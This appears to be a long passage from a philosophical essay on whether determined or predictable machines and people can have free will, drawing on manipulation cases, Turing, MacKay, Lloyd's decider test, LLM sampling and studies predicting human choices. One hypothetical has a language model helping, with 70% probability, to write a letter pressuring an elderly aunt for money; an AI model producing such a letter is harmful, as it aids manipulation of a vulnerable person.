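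The reply is easier to accept for Ernie. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer considers an ordinary couple who conceive Ernie with quite specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions are irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. A critic can answer that Diana, unlike the parents, knows her plan will succeed. That answer would have less force for a trained model, because its developers can't know what it will do in every conversation.

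Anthropic takes a view close to Frankfurt's in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. It hopes that Claude's choices can be Claude's own even though training shaped them, and reasons that everyone's character comes from somewhere. The freedom it has in mind is acting and thinking in coherent, rational ways that the model endorses. This is a company's statement about its own product, not evidence that the product has such freedom. Beth also endorsed her new values, and Anthropic says it does not treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement.

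### Finding a difference between manipulation and upbringing

Other compatibilists accept both claims the objector needs, that manipulation removes freedom and that ordinary causes do not. They disagree about what makes the two different.

One proposal is that manipulation removes freedom by bypassing a person's ability to control her own mind. Beth had considered reasons for her old way of life, and the brainwashers bypassed them. Parents, by contrast, influence a child who gradually becomes able to answer back. The proposal explains Beth's case well, and it would also cover a person whose values were changed overnight by a freak electromagnetic storm. But it doesn't apply to Ernie, who did not yet exist when Diana made the zygote and so had no abilities to bypass. The same is true of a model's initial training. If bypassing is what removes freedom, retraining a model to hold different values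 threatens its freedom more than giving it its first values does.

Another proposal is that Ernie differs from ordinary people because he carries out someone else's intention, Diana's. That would count against machines too, and more heavily the more precisely their designers planned what they would do. The storm case is a difficulty for this proposal, because the person in it seems just as blameless as Beth although nobody planned anything.

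Buckareff defends a difference that applies only to the button. He starts from a case by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads your intentions and decides to send your muscles the signals needed to carry them out. Your arm goes up as you intended, but whether it does is up to him. Most philosophers who discuss such cases deny that you raised it. Buckareff argues that when the neuroscientists guarantee Plum's decision by intervening in his brain, Plum doesn't decide intentionally at all, so the question whether he decides freely doesn't arise. On this view, when researchers reverse a language model's choice by editing its internal state, the new choice is their doing. The argument doesn't apply to a model that nobody has altered since it was trained.

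De Marco and Cyr report a general worry about these proposals, that for any difference a compatibilist names, an opponent can probably invent a case without it. They also describe cases that trouble libertarians. Suppose manipulators give a kind woman a murderer's values, but nothing settles in advance which of two neighbours she will kill, or whether she will faint before choosing. She has alternatives and her choice is undetermined, yet she hardly seems responsible for the murder. So adding some indeterminism to a designed machine would not be enough to answer the complaint that someone else designed it.

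### If nobody is the source

A sceptic about free will accepts Pereboom's last step and extends it to everyone. Mickelson thinks Mele's story leads to this view. On this diagnosis, the problem in Ernie's case is that he did not create himself, which has nothing to do with determinism. Nobody else creates himself either, in any kind of universe.

Galen Strawson turned this thought into what he calls the Basic Argument. In outline:

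1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are, mentally speaking.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you would therefore have to be ultimately responsible for how you are, at least in the respects that matter to the act.
3. To be responsible for how you are, you would have to have chosen to be that way, on the basis of some values or preferences.
4. To be responsible for that choice, you would have to be responsible for those values, which means having chosen them on the basis of earlier ones, and so on without end.
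5. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

The argument does not depend on determinism, because if chance altered your character, you did not choose that either. Courtenage used the same regress against machines that rewrite their own code, arguing that they would judge the old code by standards they did not choose. Strawson would say that the soldier's son also judged his father's values by standards he did not choose.

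Compatibilists usually reject (2). Strawson uses "ultimate responsibility" to mean the kind that could make it just to punish someone in hell or reward him in heaven, and a compatibilist can agree that nobody has that. A court asks whether the accused understood what he was doing and could control it, without asking whether he made himself. But a compatibilist who gives this answer can't then require a machine to have made itself.

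Pereboom, too, denies only one kind of responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* calls basic desert. In this sense, blame or punishment is justified purely by what someone did, whatever good or harm it leads to. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom grants that agent causation might give people the control that basic desert requires, but thinks it can't be reconciled with our best physical theories.

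Pereboom develops a forward-looking theory of responsibility to replace the one based on desert, as Caruso (2014) notes. If a friend lies to you, you can ask her why, tell her what you think the lie shows about her and expect her to take that seriously. The purpose is to protect people from further lies, repair the friendship and help her become more honest. None of this requires that she deserve to suffer. Pereboom also holds that society may detain someone dangerous for the same reason it may quarantine the carrier of a serious disease, who has done nothing to deserve it.

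If the sceptics are right, machines lack the freedom that desert requires, and so do their programmers. The objection would be correct about computers but would no longer set them apart from people. It would matter instead whether a person or machine can respond to the kind of conversation you might have with the friend. A thermostat can't, so there is no point in reproaching it. But suppose a delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp, and someone explains to it why this is wrong. If the robot then keeps doorways and lifts clear as well, in buildings it has never visited, the explanation has done some of what Pereboom thinks blame is for.

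A developer could get the same behaviour by retraining the robot overnight without giving it any reason. That would protect wheelchair users equally well. But it would be more like what the dean did to Beth than what you did with your friend, because the change would not have come from the robot understanding what it had done wrong.

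## Whether predictable behaviour can be free

In Mele's story, the goddess Diana arranged Ernie's life and also knew everything he would do. Knowing what will happen is different from arranging it, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse without arranging it. People who deny that a computer is free often argue only from predictability, saying that anyone who has the program can work out what the machine will do.

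Creature and Creator's *Determined to Be Free* presents the same idea about people as a bet. A neuroscientist watches activity in parts of your brain and offers to bet that she can predict what you will do. If you accept, you are supposed to believe in free will, and if you refuse, you are supposed to be a determinist. But someone can refuse such a bet and still believe in free will. List thinks that he orders a non-alcoholic drink freely, even though he would be foolish to bet against the friends who predict that he will order one.

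### Determined, predictable and predicted

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of a predictable world in the early nineteenth century. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the exact state of everything at one moment, and can therefore work out the whole future. His picture combines determinism, the claim that the present state of the world settles every later state, with the separate claim that a sufficiently powerful mind could calculate those later states.

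Behaviour is predictable in principle if someone inside the world could work it out beforehand, given the best possible instruments and unlimited computing power. Something can be determined without being predictable in this sense. In an example from Turing (1950), moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If the laws of nature are deterministic but no possible instrument can locate an electron that precisely, then whether the man dies is already settled, but nobody in the world can predict it. Laplace's hypothetical intelligence could, but only because Laplace assumed it had perfect knowledge to start with.

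Behaviour can also be predictable in principle when nobody predicts it in practice. When mathematicians start a long computer search for a new prime number, the same program running on a faster computer could reach the result first. If nobody has a faster computer, the mathematicians have to wait for their own search to finish.

Successfully predicting something does not prove that it was determined. On the standard view of quantum physics, nothing determines when a particular radium atom will decay, yet a physicist can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radium will be left in a thousand years.

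The objector is right that computers come closer than people, in one respect, to Laplace's ideal of predictability. Turing pointed out that a digital computer moves between clearly separate states, so small errors do not grow as they do in the weather. Someone who knows its state reasonably well now can know it reasonably well many steps later. But being harder to predict does not show that a person is undetermined. According to the website Information Philosopher, Herbert Feigl and Paul Meehl argued in 1974 that practical difficulty in predicting is no reason to reject determinism. Suppes (1994), in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, went further and held that we could never tell from data whether an unstable system is deterministic.

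### Turing's replies

In 1950 Turing discussed the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, because he guessed what they would do from hurried calculations and forgot what he had assumed. He would have been surprised less often if he had been more careful, so his surprise depended as much on him as on the machines.

Turing had a better point about why people expect no surprises from computers. He thought they assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. The rules of chess determine whether White can always force a win, but nobody has worked out the answer, even though millions of people know the rules.

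Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. Testing every possible number at that speed would take roughly 600 million years, but someone who could read the program could work out any result with pencil and paper.

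Turing was answering the argument that human beings cannot be machines because no complete set of laws governs their behaviour. He asked how anyone could know that no such laws exist. Complete laws did govern the Manchester program's replies, yet an observer might watch for a thousand years without finding them. So our failure to predict a person fully is weak evidence that the person's behaviour is undetermined. For the same reason, failing to understand a machine's behaviour is not grounds for concluding that the machine is free.

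In a third remark, from a 1948 report that Proudfoot quotes, Turing wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might think a machine intelligent while another did not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Turing suggested an experiment in which a weak chess player plays an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or someone working through a written program by hand. He expected the first player to find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing.

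### Whether freedom depends on who is watching

Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept, and Proudfoot argues that he thought of free will in the same way. Philosophers now call such concepts "response-dependent", and colour is the usual example. A tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light, although none of its particles is red. On Proudfoot's reading, something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. On this reading, something whose behaviour is determined can still have free will, just as a tomato made of colourless particles can still be red.

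For a machine, the normal observer is something like a teacher. Turing wanted a schoolmaster to educate his learning machine but to be forbidden from knowing in detail how it worked. If the machine then did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that it "had originated something".

The philosopher Jack Copeland reads Turing differently. On his account, as Proudfoot presents it, a human brain may be partly random, and a deterministic machine can imitate one convincingly. On this reading, the machine's appearance of free will is a "mere sham", but it is not altogether unreasonable to call the machine a brain, because it imitates one so well. Proudfoot objects that someone who credits a machine with originating things thinks it does more than imitate.

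Turing's wording favours Proudfoot on this point. He used the word "sham" only for the possibility that people really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it, and he said he did not know how we could decide whether that was so. But Proudfoot's reading is also a reconstruction. Turing called intelligence, not free will, an emotional concept, and he said in 1950 that he would not himself describe a computer with a random element as having free will.

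Whether or not Turing held it, this account of freedom has a difficulty that the same account of colour doesn't. When we decide what colour a tomato is, we disregard colour-blind people because they miss a difference that others can see. Here we would have to disregard people who have read the program, and they know more about the machine than the teacher does. Proudfoot can answer that neither the machine nor its freedom changes when the teacher opens the cabinet, because only normal observers count, but she then needs a reason to trust the less informed observer. She acknowledges a related worry that morality may require a more substantial account of free will.

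### A lamp that defeats its forecaster

Machines surprised Turing because he calculated hastily, and his challenge to predict a program's replies was hard because he hid the program. Other limits on prediction remain however much the forecaster knows, and some writers have thought these a more promising basis for freedom.

Imagine a lamp that can light up red or green. At noon a forecaster puts a card marked "red" or "green" into a slot, and a minute later the lamp lights up in the other colour, because an electrician has wired it that way. Let *P* be the colour on the card and *A* the colour of the lamp.

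The wiring ensures that *A* = not-*P*.

A correct forecast requires that *P* = *A*.

Together these give *P* = not-*P*, and neither colour satisfies that equation.

Even if the forecaster knows everything about the lamp, she can't put the right answer in the slot. If she has decided to put in the red card, she knows that the lamp will turn green, and she can tell a friend or write it down privately.

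Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. It rules out a forecaster who belongs to the world and always gives correct forecasts to everything in it. Takács goes too far in concluding from it that an omniscient predictor cannot exist and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. A determinist claims that the earlier state of the world allows only one colour, which is true of the lamp, but need not claim that a forecast of that colour would still be correct if it were given to the lamp.

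People can defeat forecasts too. If you tell Anya that she is about to order coffee, she may order tea to prove you wrong, and she will probably feel that this shows she has free will. But an electrician can wire a lamp to do the opposite of what is forecast. If Anya is freer than the lamp, it must be because of how she came to defy the forecast. Perhaps she could have considered it and gone along with it.

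### MacKay's breakfast

The physicist Donald MacKay made a subtler argument about the same situation in 1960. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of your brain, calculates that you will choose porridge over prunes, and shows you the forecast before you decide. If you come to believe it, your brain changes, but her calculation was based on its earlier state.

She could try again, allowing for the effect of your belief, and might find a forecast that will come true if you believe it. But she has worked out what will happen only on the assumption that you believe it, so you wouldn't necessarily be mistaken to disbelieve it. MacKay concluded that, before you decide, no forecast exists that you would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve.

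This is not true of everything you do. If the scientist tells you that you are about to sneeze, you will sneeze whatever you think of her forecast. MacKay used this difference to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones.

MacKay accepted that people watching silently from the next room can be right to believe the original forecast. He wrote in a later note that the relevant conditional statements differ in truth-value for the agent and the onlookers.

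MacKay's argument explains why you can't treat your choice of breakfast as a settled fact while you are still making it. But suppose the scientist seals her forecast in an envelope, and you open it after breakfast and find that it correctly says "porridge". MacKay can say that you would not have been bound to believe the forecast before you chose, but that doesn't answer the objector, who claimed only that the choice was already settled. The correct forecast gives him no reason to doubt that.

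The lamp also ought not to believe any card the forecaster puts in the slot. MacKay could fairly reply that a lamp doesn't believe anything. In that case, since the forecaster fails for both you and the lamp, the important difference between you is that you have beliefs and act on them.

### A program that forecasts itself

The lamp needs someone to give it a forecast, but a computer program can calculate a forecast about itself and then do the opposite. The usual proof that the halting problem is unsolvable works this way. It shows that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, and it goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s.

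1. Suppose that someone has written a program *H* that always answers this question correctly.
2. Use *H* to write another program, *D*. When someone gives *D* the text of a program, it uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If *H* reports that it would stop, *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* reports that it would run forever, *D* stops.
3. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* reports that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever. If *H* reports that *D* will run forever, *D* stops.
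4. *H* is wrong in both cases, so nobody can have written it.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) applied an argument like the one above to decisions. He uses "decider" to mean anything that takes in a problem and works out a yes or a no. The argument shows that no general method can tell, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. This holds even for completely deterministic deciders.

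Real decisions have deadlines, though. A dog that hasn't fled by a certain point has to fight. If we count silence at the deadline as a no, we can always forecast a decider's answer by running a copy of it until time is up. But Lloyd used a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to prove that any general method of forecasting must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. Suppose a method could always forecast a decider's answer within the time the decider is allowed. Then someone could build a decider that uses the method to forecast its own answer and gives the opposite one before the deadline, which would make the forecast wrong.

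These theorems are about methods that have to work for every decider, so they don't prevent someone from predicting a particular person very well. Lloyd gives an example from his own life. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly what he was going to order.

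### Four questions for a phone

Lloyd thinks these results explain why people feel free, since they can't know what they will decide without working through the decision. He turned the idea into a test, which the candidate takes alone.

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning, which means any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
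4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A candidate that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system does much better. It allocates memory to itself as well as to other programs, and the only way to find out how it will do so is to run the calculation.

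Lloyd admits that an engineer could build a very simple machine to print "yes, yes, yes, no" whatever the questions. He considers this cheating and thinks it harms only the cheat. A language model presents a similar problem, because it could give the four answers by imitating what people write about themselves.

Even if a candidate answers honestly and passes the test, this shows only that it is likely to believe in its own freedom, and Lloyd does not claim more. He says that a compatibilist can take his results as support for a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take them as explaining the illusion of free will.

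### The cook and the safe

Astronomers can predict where Jupiter will be without following every gas molecule in it, because Kepler's laws give them a shortcut. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems have no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. His examples include grids of black and white cells in which a simple rule determines each row from the row above. For certain rules, nobody seems able to find out what row 1,000 looks like without working through the 999 rows before it.

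Wolfram suspected that human brains are like this too, which would explain why the will appears free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, accept this criticism and look for something related that is closer to actual freedom.

Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. In a deterministic world, scientists scan John and his apartment one evening and lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that simulates what he will do. If the simulation finishes early, they can show John the result before he thinks of his wife. If it finishes late, they open the safe after breakfast and show him that the result depended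 only on the previous night's data. Krumm and Müller argue that the computer's speed can't matter, so if the forecast threatens John's freedom in one case, it threatens it in the other.

This is a good objection to basing freedom on the slowness of prediction, including the slowness that Lloyd's second theorem guarantees, because an engineer doesn't make John less free by buying a faster computer to predict him.

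Krumm and Müller ask instead whether the simulation must contain something that corresponds to John's memories of his wife. If a computer could get "omelette" by some unrelated method, John might rightly worry that his thoughts had nothing to do with his choice. But suppose every successful simulation has to go through counterparts of those thoughts, and John is the pattern of his thoughts rather than the matter in his apartment. Then the computer in the safe produced the answer by running another John. They call this computational sourcehood.

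They conjecture that it is common, meaning that for most programs, any computer that can reproduce the output of every program must go through some form of step-by-step simulation. They prove some related results but do not settle the conjecture, partly because step-by-step simulation is hard to define exactly.

If the conjecture is true, it gives John a good answer to the complaint that his thoughts were irrelevant. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that someone else was the source of his action, because Diana would still have planned Ernie's life, even though she would have had to work through all of it to do so. The conjecture would also apply to most programs, including a great many that only shuffle digits, so being a source in this sense can't be enough for free will.

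### "Help" or "refuse"

All these limits apply to deterministic systems. Someone might hope to do better by adding real chance, and language models clearly show what that would contribute.

Suppose a user asks a model to write a letter pressing an elderly aunt to lend him money. For simplicity, suppose also that the next word must be "help" or "refuse", and that the model gives "help" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. The software running the model then draws a number *u* between 0 and 1.

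- If *u* is less than 0.7, the output is "help".
- If *u* is 0.7 or more, the output is "refuse".

The user gets his letter if *u* = 0.42 but not if *u* = 0.85. The rest of the model's reply depends on the chosen word, so one number can change the whole answer.

Usually *u* comes from a fixed rule that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. If an engineer restores the seed and repeats the request, the rule gives the same *u*, which leads to the same word as long as the rest of the arithmetic is also the same. The output is therefore determined even though the user can't predict it.

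If the engineer replaces the rule with a radioactive source, nothing earlier determines *u*, and in 1,000 runs the model will help about 700 times and refuse about 300. The request, the weights and the two probabilities are the same whether it helps or refuses. Only *u* differs, and *u* has nothing to do with the aunt or her money. If the engineer turned sampling off, so that the software always chose the more probable word, the model would help every time. Whatever in the model favours helping would then have more control over the result than it had with the radioactive source.

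In a passage that Proudfoot quotes, Turing proposed giving a learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices. An experimenter could fake ten of the digits to steer the machine's development. Ten binary digits can be arranged in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so about one machine in 1,024 would get the same ten digits by chance and go through the same steps as the steered machine. If the machine does not control its choices when the experimenter supplies the digits, it is hard to see how it controls them when chance does.

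### Different answers with sampling turned off

Language models often give different answers to the same request even when the software always chooses the most probable word. Horace He and colleagues explained this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025.

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adds 100, it rounds the total to 101.

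A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This alters the results only slightly, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The team asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

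So the apparent spontaneity came from how many other people were using the server. The Singapore judges defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. By that definition, the original service would not have been deterministic from the user's point of view. Yet the variation required no chance event, and someone who knew about all the other requests and how the server grouped them could in principle have worked out every word.

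### Kane's answer to the problem of luck

Libertarians about free will face the same difficulty when they say that some human choices are undetermined. According to the luck objection, if nothing about a person settles what she chooses, her choice seems to be a matter of luck.

In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that quantum physics removed science's moral opposition to free will. By 1939 he saw a problem with this, which he set out in a passage quoted by Information Philosopher. If behaviour within the limits of quantum uncertainty is wholly a matter of chance, it depends "on chance and not on volition". If it isn't wholly a matter of chance, those limits are irrelevant, because physicists calculate them by assuming that it is.

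A libertarian needs choices that are neither determined nor random. The philosopher Balaguer's definition requires that some of a person's decisions be undetermined and appropriately non-random, and that the indeterminacy itself produce the non-randomness. This requirement is clear, but it looks very hard to meet.

Robert Kane gave the best-known account of how it might happen. In his example, a businesswoman is hurrying to a meeting important for her career when she sees someone attacking a stranger in an alley. Kane supposes that she is trying both to stop and help and to get to her meeting, and that the conflict creates indeterminacy in her brain, so that nothing settles beforehand which effort will succeed. Whether she stops or goes on, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own.

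Kane compares her with a man who brings his arm down on a glass table, intending to break it, though it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have.

This shows that chance doesn't always remove responsibility, but it is less successful in explaining control. An exact double of the businesswoman could make the same two efforts and go on to her meeting while the first woman stops. Nothing about their characters, reasons or efforts would explain the difference. Kane would say that each woman brought about her own choice willingly, and that this is all the control an undetermined choice allows. Critics reply that it was still a matter of luck which choice each woman made. Information Philosopher makes a similar objection to the idea, which it attributes to Kane among others, that the brain amplifies tiny quantum events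 into decisions. If a choice comes from an amplified random event, the choice itself seems random.

The model that helped with the letter would not count as free on Kane's account in any case. The software draws *u* after the model has calculated its probabilities, and there is no reason to think the model was trying to refuse while also trying to help. An engineer could move the randomness earlier, into a contest between two planning processes with opposing goals. Anyone who accepted Kane's account but denied that this machine was free would then have to explain why those processes aren't efforts.

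Although Kane was a libertarian, he thought that a determined, predictable choice could be free if the person's own earlier undetermined choices had formed the character behind it. The businesswoman might stop to help so often over the years that helping becomes part of her character. If she then stops one day without any inner conflict, just as her friends expected, Kane would still count that as a free act.

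### Predictable for a good reason

List, who doesn't require that history, argues that someone may be predictable because she chooses for reasons other people understand. If you leave your wallet at an honest friend's house, you can be almost certain she will return it with the money still inside. You would be less certain if she were drunk or feverish and so had less control over what she did.

Suppes called a movement voluntary if someone can predict it from a goal but nobody can predict it from the laws of physics and the initial conditions. For example, when he or his wife goes out for milk and bread, he can predict that the shopper will arrive within a few metres of the shop door and then come home. A physicist who knew only the positions and forces at the start could not predict this, because traffic and stop lights interfere and the shopper keeps correcting course.

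The definition also covers a bird diving for a fish. Suppes was willing to include a thermostat in a weak sense, although he did not think it an ideal example because only its parts move. He also allowed another agent to set the goal, so a delivery robot could move voluntarily in his sense if people could predict where it was going only by knowing what it had to deliver. This is much less than free will under List's three conditions, but it means that a machine's predictability is no evidence against its freedom until we know how people are predicting it. We predict that the honest friend will return the wallet because we know her reasons, but we can predict a calculator's answer without supposing that it has any.

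An incompatibilist can accept all of this. List's friends predict his order from his tastes, but he might still surprise them. Laplace's intelligence would predict it from the state of the world before he was born, and would foresee any surprise as well. The incompatibilist thinks that the facts that would make this second prediction possible rule out freedom, and those facts would be the same even if nobody ever predicted anything. List acknowledges the worry that a system whose state fully determines its next step never faces "a genuine fork in the road". He answers that the fork exists at the level of agents. An incompatibilist who rejects that answer need not mention prediction. He will think that Turing's unpredictable Manchester program and an ordinary pocket calculator lack freedom for the same reason, because neither could have given any other reply.

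## What experiments show about predicting people and about judging them free

Psychologists have measured how predictable human beings are, which people who complain that machines are predictable usually assume they are not. They have also asked people whether someone would still be free if her decisions were perfectly predicted, and whether a robot could be free at all.

### Ten million choices

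Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play next. They wrote out each person's session as text and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on these texts to predict what the person would choose. They called the new model Centaur.

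The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. At each step Centaur received the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, then assigned a probability to each possible next choice. Its score for each choice was −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to the option the participant chose. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% to each of two options scores 0.69.

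The team compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 models that psychologists and statisticians had designed for particular kinds of task. They also used experiments that differed from those in the training data.

| What the models had to predict | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
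| A slot machine task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur would score 0.44 if it gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64% every time. The equivalent figure for the specialised models is 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment, but the comparison slightly disadvantaged the specialised models, because psychologists normally adjust them to each person and here each model used the same settings for everyone.

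Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives Centaur's accuracy as up to 64% across a series of experiments, but that figure comes from a single study of economic games. In that study, Centaur correctly guessed 64% of the human players' responses and only 35% of an artificial player's.

### What the predictions rest on

A friend who predicts that you will return a lost wallet is relying on your reasons. Someone could also predict you quite well without considering your reasons, by assuming that you will do whatever you did last time. Critics of Centaur suspect that its predictions depend too much on people repeating their past choices.

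Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a simple game to illustrate the problem. One of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swap. A model that usually predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns. But if the model plays the game by itself, it tends to stay with the machine that paid more at first long after the swap.

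When the team let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never changed machines, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, in a different slot machine task, and reported that it won about as much as people do and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that in that task Centaur did not reproduce how people's choices change with the number of turns left. Both results may be right, because a model can win as much as people do without playing the way they do.

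Other critics changed the text given to Centaur. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat the specialised models with no description of the task, and attributed much of its advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur did not follow it and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

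Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. That seems too strong, because the rest of the text described a participant who was plainly not answering "J" every time. A human forecaster who noticed this would also have disregarded the instruction to answer "J". Centaur did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information the alterations removed.

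Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion more thoroughly on smaller models trained in the same way. In 27 experiments they kept people's earlier choices but replaced what the participants had seen, and the result of each choice, with generic words. The models lost about three quarters of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. So the record of past choices can't by itself explain the success of such models, which also depends on information about what the person was choosing between and how earlier choices turned out.

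Centaur is still not a theory of why people make the choices they do. Oh and Gobet say that models of this kind explain nothing about how people make choices, and recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict.

### What the models could not predict

That amount may be limited. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models scored almost the same on new participants in familiar experiments, even though the largest had more than twenty times as many weights as the smallest. Larger models would presumably have scored higher if there had been much more to find. But Oh and Gobet say the training method could be holding all the models back. The larger models also did clearly better on unfamiliar experiments.

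Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for a limit on how well people's choices can be predicted. Each of 1,392 participants saw four plays on two slot machines and then chose freely between the machines, either once or six times. Someone with six choices has more reason to try the machine that looks worse, because they can use what they learn in later choices. People given six choices explored more, and their choices were also more erratic.

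If the erratic choices followed some complicated rule, a powerful neural network should find part of it and therefore improve more on the six-choice games than on the one-choice games.

| Correct predictions of the first free choice | One choice to make | Six choices to make |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 81% | 73% |
| Neural networks | 81% | 73% |
| Neural networks that know which participant is choosing | 82% | 76% |

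The networks did not close the gap. Including the participant's identity helped somewhat, but a simple model fitted to each person separately had nearly the same gap of six percentage points. Carrying over information from earlier games did not close the gap either. Luo and colleagues conclude that this kind of exploration is substantially random.

The results are good evidence that a better model would not have found a simple rule about the choices and rewards. They are weaker evidence that nothing determined the choices, because the networks had no data from the participants' brains. A language model's sampled words look just as random to a user who doesn't know the seed.

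So the contrast between predictable machines and unpredictable people is partly right, at least for tasks like these. But people's unpredictability is weak evidence that they are free, because they became harder to predict when trying things at random was useful, and programmers add randomness to search programs for the same reason.

### Reading a decision from the brain

Neuroscientists have tried to predict choices from brain activity. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked 14 volunteers in a scanner to press a left or a right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters changed on a screen, and the volunteers reported which letter they had seen when they made up their minds. A program could use activity near the front of the brain to predict which button a volunteer would press, up to ten seconds before the volunteer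 was aware of having decided. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ten-second lead attracted more attention than the 60% accuracy. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska pointed out that people who try to press buttons spontaneously fall into patterns, and that a program given only the earlier presses could predict the next one about as well as the brain scans could. The scanner may therefore have picked up traces of the previous decision rather than an early stage of the next one. In 2013 Soon's team reported predicting with similar accuracy, about four seconds ahead, whether volunteers would choose to add or subtract two numbers.

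Predictions from electrodes inside the brain are more accurate but reach less far ahead. According to the blog *Why Evolution Is True* (2011), Itzhak Fried's team recorded individual neurons and could predict, with more than 80% accuracy and about 700 milliseconds ahead, when someone would decide to press a button.

All these volunteers made choices with nothing at stake. Predicting their button presses does little to explain how a student weighs her reasons for and against revising for an exam. If brain activity precedes her decision, that doesn't show that her reasons have no effect on it. In a 2015 article for *Scientific American*, Eddy Nahmias describes lying awake comparing possible opening sentences. He argues that the activity in his neurons explains both how he came to consider those options and why he has free will.

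Scientists who call free will an illusion usually assume that ordinary people would disagree with them. According to the philosopher Marcelo Fischborn, they reason that our ordinary idea of free will requires that earlier unconscious brain activity does not determine our decisions, and that experiments show it does. The first premise is a claim about what people think, so researchers can test it by asking them.

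### Jill's cap and Universe A

*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) describes a study in which students at Georgia State University read a story set in the future. A woman called Jill wears a brain-scanning cap for a month, and neuroscientists use it to correctly predict every decision she makes before she is aware of making it. Nahmias reported in his *Scientific American* article that 80% of the students thought such technology possible and 87% said Jill still had free will.

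In another version, the neuroscientists could also use the device to change what Jill decided. Students were then much less willing to call the affected decisions free. They seem to have reacted as most people do to Pereboom's case of Professor Plum and the button. They objected to someone else interfering with Jill rather than to someone knowing what she would do.

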